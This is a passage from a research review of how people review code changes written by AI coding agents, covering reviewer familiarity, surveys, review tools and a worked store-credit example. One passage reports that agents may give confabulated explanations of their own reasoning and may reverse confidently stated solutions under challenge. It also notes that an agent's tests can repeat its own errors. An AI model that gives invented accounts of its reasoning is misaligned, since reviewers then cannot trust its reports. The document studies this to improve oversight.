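3. It looks for the name in the project as it stood before the agent's change, and finds it in `addresses.py`.
4. It checks whether the pull request had changed `addresses.py` by the time she commented. If not, the comment counts.

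By this method, 6.5% of the 92,042 comments on agents' changes named existing code outside the change. Names can match by coincidence, especially in a large project. To estimate how often this happens, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size. He found matches for 1.1% of comments when he used the next project in order of size, and 1.4% when he used randomly chosen projects, in the same programming language where possible.

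The program misses many references. It ignores a function name that is defined in more than five files, because the reviewer could mean any of them. It also misses "We already have something for this", because that comment doesn't name anything. And it misses some of the most valuable knowledge a reviewer can offer, because nobody has written that knowledge in the code. If Agnes warned the agent about the schools' payment terms, for example, the program would find no match.

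Farrag checked a sample of 600 comments on agent and human code, using language models and, for some, human readers. On agents' changes, about 82% of the program's flags were correct, but it had found only 59% of the true references. Correcting for both errors raises the share from 6.5% to about 9% (6.5% × 0.82 ÷ 0.59). This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 21 missed references.

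Reviewers named outside code more often in larger projects. A tenfold increase in the number of code files raised the odds by 35%, which would take a share from 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the rise occurred between small and medium-sized projects, and the trend is unclear above about 3,000 files. Larger projects have more existing code to point to, and agents may also see a smaller part of it.

The second explanation predicts a steeper rise for agents than for people who work in the project. In his planned comparison, Farrag found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared when he adjusted for which agent wrote the code and in which month. He compared how the shares rose with project size, not the shares themselves. A direct comparison would be misleading because the program found 59% of the references on agents' changes but 39% on human ones.

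Farrag also expected insiders to mention code outside the pull request more often than other reviewers, but they didn't. On agents' changes, their odds of doing so were 11% lower, but the margin of error includes no difference. Perhaps outsiders can find existing functions by searching or by asking an AI tool. Insider status may also be a poor guide to who knows the code.

### Had the reviewers worked on the files before?

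None of these studies answers this question, and we found no other that does. Cynthia and colleagues measured experience across a whole project, and Farrag recorded only whether GitHub listed the reviewer as an insider.

Research on agent-written pull requests most needs to measure how familiar reviewers are with the files they review. In a Microsoft study that predates coding agents, reviewers who had reviewed a file before made far more useful comments. If the same is true for agent-written changes, the large number of pull requests merged by the person who requested them would be a concern mainly where that person had never worked on the files.

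Much of the data is already public, including the projects' histories and Farrag's identifiers for the comments and pull requests he studied. Researchers could count how often each reviewer had previously changed or reviewed the file, and note whether the reviewer had also requested the agent's change. They would need to exclude earlier changes that an agent wrote and the reviewer only submitted.

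## Can a reviewer check an agent's change in code they do not know?

A competent reviewer who has never seen the files can probably check whether an agent's change works as described, but is likely to miss conflicts with unwritten rules. This conclusion comes mostly from studies of human-written code. Nobody appears to have given the same agent-written change to reviewers who knew the files and reviewers who didn't.

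### Three reasons for doubt

The argument against relying on such a reviewer has three steps:

1. People who don't know the files write less useful comments.
2. Agents make it easy to change code that nobody involved knows.
3. An agent may be unable to explain reliably why it wrote the code as it did, so the reviewer can't make up for missing knowledge by asking.

If all three are true, a team can merge a change although nobody understood the code around it.

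Studies conflict on whether reviewers write less useful comments on code they do not know. At Microsoft, comments from first-time reviewers of a file were far less likely to be useful than comments from others, but in Nova, having reviewed the file before made no detectable difference. Neither study counted the faults that reviewers missed. Both covered human-written code, where a confused reviewer could ask the author. Without that help, unfamiliar reviewers might do worse on agents' changes. Their usefulness density could still go up, because they may ask fewer questions, and questions often count as not useful.

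There is even less evidence on how often agents change code that nobody involved knows. It is plausible that they do, since Ruth once had to read the bookshop's accounting code before she could change it, and now she can ask for the change in a sentence. Larger changes would be a rough sign of this because they tend to reach more code, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies disagree about whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones. Many of these studies use the same collection, AIDev, and get opposite results depending on which agents and projects they include. Even when a change is large, the person who requested it may know the files well.

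An agent can answer a reviewer's questions. But in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's account of its own reasoning may be confabulated, meaning it sounds plausible but doesn't describe how the agent reached its solution. They also describe agents that present a solution confidently and then reverse completely when a user challenges them.

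This is a bigger problem when a reviewer asks why the code does something than when she asks where. The agent can name the file and line that set `paid_at`, and Priya can look. But if she asks why the code cancels unpaid orders after thirty days, the agent may give a sensible reason that has nothing to do with the bookshop. Human authors can also forget their reasons or invent them afterwards, but a colleague who chose thirty days after a phone call with the sales manager can at least tell her about the call.

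### Project experience, tests and small changes

Knowing the project, having good tests and keeping the change small should all help a reviewer who doesn't know the files. A team could argue that with all three, she doesn't need to know them.

To spot some problems, a reviewer needs to know the project but not the files. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests, compared with 91.0% of human ones. Most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change or the pull request being too large. A colleague who follows the project could spot a duplicate without having opened the files. In Nova, reviewers with more coding experience in the project also tended to write slightly more useful comments. But even someone who knows the project well may not know all its rules.

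Tests can replace knowledge of the code if someone has put that knowledge into them, as Ruth could with the schools' payment terms. A test that an agent writes for its own change is weaker evidence. For example, an agent might write the program that cancels unpaid orders and a test that checks whether it cancels an unpaid order dated 31 days ago. The test would pass because it makes the same mistake as the code, which is to ignore the schools' payment terms.

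Small changes take less time to read, but they can depend on just as much outside knowledge. The fault in Ruth's program for cancelling orders, for example, was in two lines. Splitting large changes still seems sensible. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, concluded that doing so supports reviewers, although reviewers don't necessarily find more faults when a review is easier.

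Showing reviewers which other code a change can affect may be a more direct remedy. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanam and colleagues with SemCIA, a tool that does this. The 11 participants, a mix of practitioners and students, reviewed code faster and found more bugs with the tool. The result is promising, but the group was very small, and the tool shows effects that a program can trace, which do not include a sixty-day agreement with schools.

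### What reviewers say they do with AI-written changes

*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each person matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. The table shows some of the answers. All the differences are statistically significant.

| What respondents said | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
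| They have checked enough when they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They have checked enough when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If they can't resolve a doubt in time, they block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If they can't resolve a doubt in time, they ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If they can't resolve a doubt in time, they approve the change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
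| To check difficult logic, they run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| To check difficult logic, they ask the author (or the person who prompted the AI) to explain | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| To check difficult logic, they rewrite part of it themselves | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents use tests more for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but they are less willing to approve an AI-written change on the basis of tests. That reluctance is reasonable if they suspect that the AI wrote the tests too. About half of respondents gave the same standard of sufficient evidence for both kinds of change.

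Reviewers who don't know the code will find it hard to meet a standard that relies on their own reasoning. Priya can't reason through all the critical cases unless she knows what they are. If she has never heard of the schools' payment terms, she could sincerely believe she had covered everything. A policy of blocking approval until doubts are resolved wouldn't help either, because she would have no doubts.

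Of the respondents, 158 said AI-written changes were harder to approve. The most common reason, given by 64 of them, was that the reviewer has to check the change against the wider project, including its business rules, earlier decisions and undocumented constraints. This is hard for a reviewer new to the code, who may lack the same information that the agent lacked.

The survey relied on self-reports. Respondents answered both sets of questions in one questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to report a contrast, and some may have described how they think they ought to review. In practice, reviewers may be more relaxed than they reported, since most of the accepted agent-authored pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues studied had no review comments. The survey's comparisons also don't separate reviewers who knew the files from those who didn't.

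*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more opinions from what appear to be the same 239 practitioners in 31 countries, so it doesn't independently confirm the first set of results. Respondents wanted evidence beyond passing automatic checks, and an identifiable person responsible for the code after the merge. The safeguards they proposed included sending AI-written changes to the owners of the affected code.

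### Does an AI label make reviewers more careful?

If reviewers are as wary of AI as they say, they should be better at rejecting wrong code when they know an AI wrote it. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues tested part of this in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). They asked 385 participants to review a change that included a proposed revision, a small edit suggested in response to a review comment. Developers can accept such edits with one click on sites like GitHub. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and labelled the revision as written by either a person or an AI.

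Participants were significantly more likely to accept wrong revisions when the code was complex. There was no good statistical evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. Deciding whether to accept one edit is a narrower task than reviewing a whole pull request, where people can consider who prompted the agent and whether the tests are good.

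The experiment varied the code but not how well reviewers knew it. Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to matter because it increases mental load and uncertainty. Unfamiliar code may also increase both. If so, a generalist would be more likely than the code's owner to accept a wrong edit, but this is an inference.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* describes a smaller study with a different result, in which Tang and colleagues studied 28 people who checked and repaired code from a language model. Those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. The results may differ because these participants were repairing code rather than deciding whether to approve it.

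Comments inside the code can also influence people. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming puzzle, with or without explanatory comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled the AI's code. The comments significantly affected how much of the code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. These programmers were solving a puzzle, not reviewing a colleague's change, but the result is a reason to be careful with an agent's explanations, since general programming skill may not protect a reviewer from their influence.

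### A tool that shows reviewers where to look

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues asked 17 practitioners what made AI-written changes that span several files hard to review. The participants wrote down 64 problems, grouped them and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust problems received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous", and lack of control received the other five. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is deciding where to look closely, because an agent presents risky and routine code with the same confidence.

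Seven of the participants then helped to design a review tool with three levels:

1. An overview shows how the change fits into the system, using diagrams and an AI-written tour of the reasons behind it.
2. A file view marks risky files and lines and shows a second AI's verdict on each file as a traffic light. It also shows the limits on what the agent may do on the developer's computer.
3. A snippet view divides the change into chunks, each the smallest set of edits that the developer can apply without breaking the program or its tests. Each chunk links to the relevant part of the instructions.

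The risk marks are meant to replace some of an owner's knowledge with the file's history. In the participants' design, rarely changed code counts as riskier than code that changes often. This would draw Priya's attention to a payment rule that nobody has changed for years. But it would also flag harmless old code and might rate the frequently edited discount rules as safe.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second AI's verdict, which comes from the same kind of system the reviewer is trying to check. They recommend using it to direct attention, not as an authority. The overview has a similar weakness, because its tour may include reasons the agent made up.

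The researchers made an animated demonstration of the tool and asked workshop participants and software professionals on social media for their opinions. They received 97 responses and discarded 54 that appeared to be AI-generated. Of the remaining 43 people, 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code was trustworthy. About a third had taken part in the workshops, so they may have been well disposed towards the design. None of the 43 used the tool for a real review, and the researchers didn't measure whether it helps people find faults.

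The design may also suit owners better than generalists. The researchers describe a situation in which the reviewer often instructed the agent and already knows the codebase well. Such a person can recognise the danger in a flagged line where Priya might see nothing wrong.

### Can an AI reviewer supply the missing knowledge?

Some AI reviewers can search a project's files and run its tools before they comment, so they can find code that a newcomer would take hours to discover. It is unclear how much this improves reviews. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects across three periods. The first was before AI reviewers arrived. In the second, language models commented on changes. In the third, agents that can look up context and run tools also commented.

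In projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually or moved quickly to agents, reviews that agents started or that involved several agents were faster than reviews by people alone. But no combination of people and AI consistently did better than people alone on both speed and quality, and most combinations had a higher risk of poor quality.

Quality in this study means the absence of six warning signs in the review process, not the absence of faults in the code. The warning signs are:

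- The decision takes more than two days.
- The same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests.
- The change has more than 500 changed lines.
- The change goes through more than three rounds of requested edits.
- The description is empty or lacks context.
- Nobody except the author takes part.

An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request always triggers the warning about using the same reviewer too often. Agents also tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, which are another warning sign. The measure of speed has the opposite bias. It favors larger changes because it divides the time a review takes by the size of the change. A 2,000-line change that takes four days scores two days per thousand lines, while a 100-line change that takes one day scores ten, so the larger change counts as five times faster. The study therefore can't show whether AI reviewers catch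 the faults that people unfamiliar with the code would miss.

*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* describes a 2024 attempt to build reviewers' experience into a model. The researchers started with CodeReviewer, a model trained on comments from GitHub, and gave more weight in training to comments by people who had written or reviewed a larger share of the project's code. They reported that the new model produced 29% more applicable comments than CodeReviewer and identified more than twice as many functional faults.

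The best version counted writing and reviewing separately and measured experience within a package (a group of related files) rather than across the whole project. This suggests that people with local experience write comments worth imitating. But a model can learn what experts usually comment on without learning what they know about a particular system. It might learn to comment on missing checks, as Agnes does, but it couldn't learn the schools' payment terms from comments that never mention them.

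Current AI reviewers have much better access to the project than that model, which saw only small pieces of code. They still can't look up a rule that exists only in someone's memory, but they might find clues to it. For example, when Ruth's program cancels unpaid orders, an AI reviewer could find the page where office staff mark orders as paid by hand and suggest asking the staff when they use it. A reviewer in Priya's position may find a good question and the name of someone to ask more useful than a judgment on the change.

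### Twelve files in four subsystems

Suppose Ruth asks an agent to change an online store's code so that customers can take refunds as store credit. The agent edits twelve files: four in the checkout, three in the refund code, three that prepare records for the separate accounting program, and two that send emails. Priya, who reviews the change, is an expert in Python but has never changed or reviewed any of these files.

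The change contains three faults. The checkout stores credit in pence, but the emails show the number as pounds, so a customer with £10 of credit reads that she has £1,000. If a customer splits a refund between card and credit, the code writes two records, although the accounting program is designed for one per order. Customers can also later move unused credit back to their card, which can require a second refund on the same payment, and the payment company refuses second refunds.

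| Question | Who or what can answer it | Support for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what the description promises? | Priya, by reading and running it | Evidence from human-written code: Mozilla developers could work out what unfamiliar scientific programs did |
| Do the emails show the right amount? | Priya, or a test that follows one refund from start to finish | Inference |
| Can a customer spend the same credit twice? | A test, if someone thinks of writing it | Inference |
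| Will the accounting program accept two records? | The owner of the accounting code, or a test with the real program | Inference from the questions reviewers ask about human-written code |
| Can customers move credit back to a card? | Someone who remembers the payment company's rule | Inference from the same questions |

The agent's own tests could miss the accounting fault if they replace the accounting program with a simple stand-in that accepts any record. Priya could notice the stand-in and ask for a test with the real program. That test would reveal the fault without an owner's help, but she would have to suspect a problem first.

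A change that touches more subsystems has more chances to break an unwritten rule. If the risk is 20% in each of four subsystems and the risks are independent, the chance of breaking at least one rule is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the owner of the accounting code reviews the change and catches any problem there, the risk in the other three is still 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so one expert isn't enough for a change like this.

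Ruth could split the change by subsystem into four pull requests of two to four files and send each to an owner. The accounting owner would then see the extra record without reading the checkout code. But if nobody read all four, the emails could still be wrong, because the code that stores pence and the code that prints pounds each look fine alone. The parts also might not work separately. In Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' terms, edits that depend on each other to run belong in one chunk, even if they are in different subsystems.

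Splitting the work into stages would avoid some of these problems. The agent could first add a credit balance that no customer can use, then let staff issue credit, then let customers spend it, and finally add the emails. Each stage would run and have its own tests. This would use what each reviewer knows, since Priya could read every stage and check that they fit together, while each owner would have to read only the files in their own subsystem. No study appears to have tested this division of work on agents' changes.
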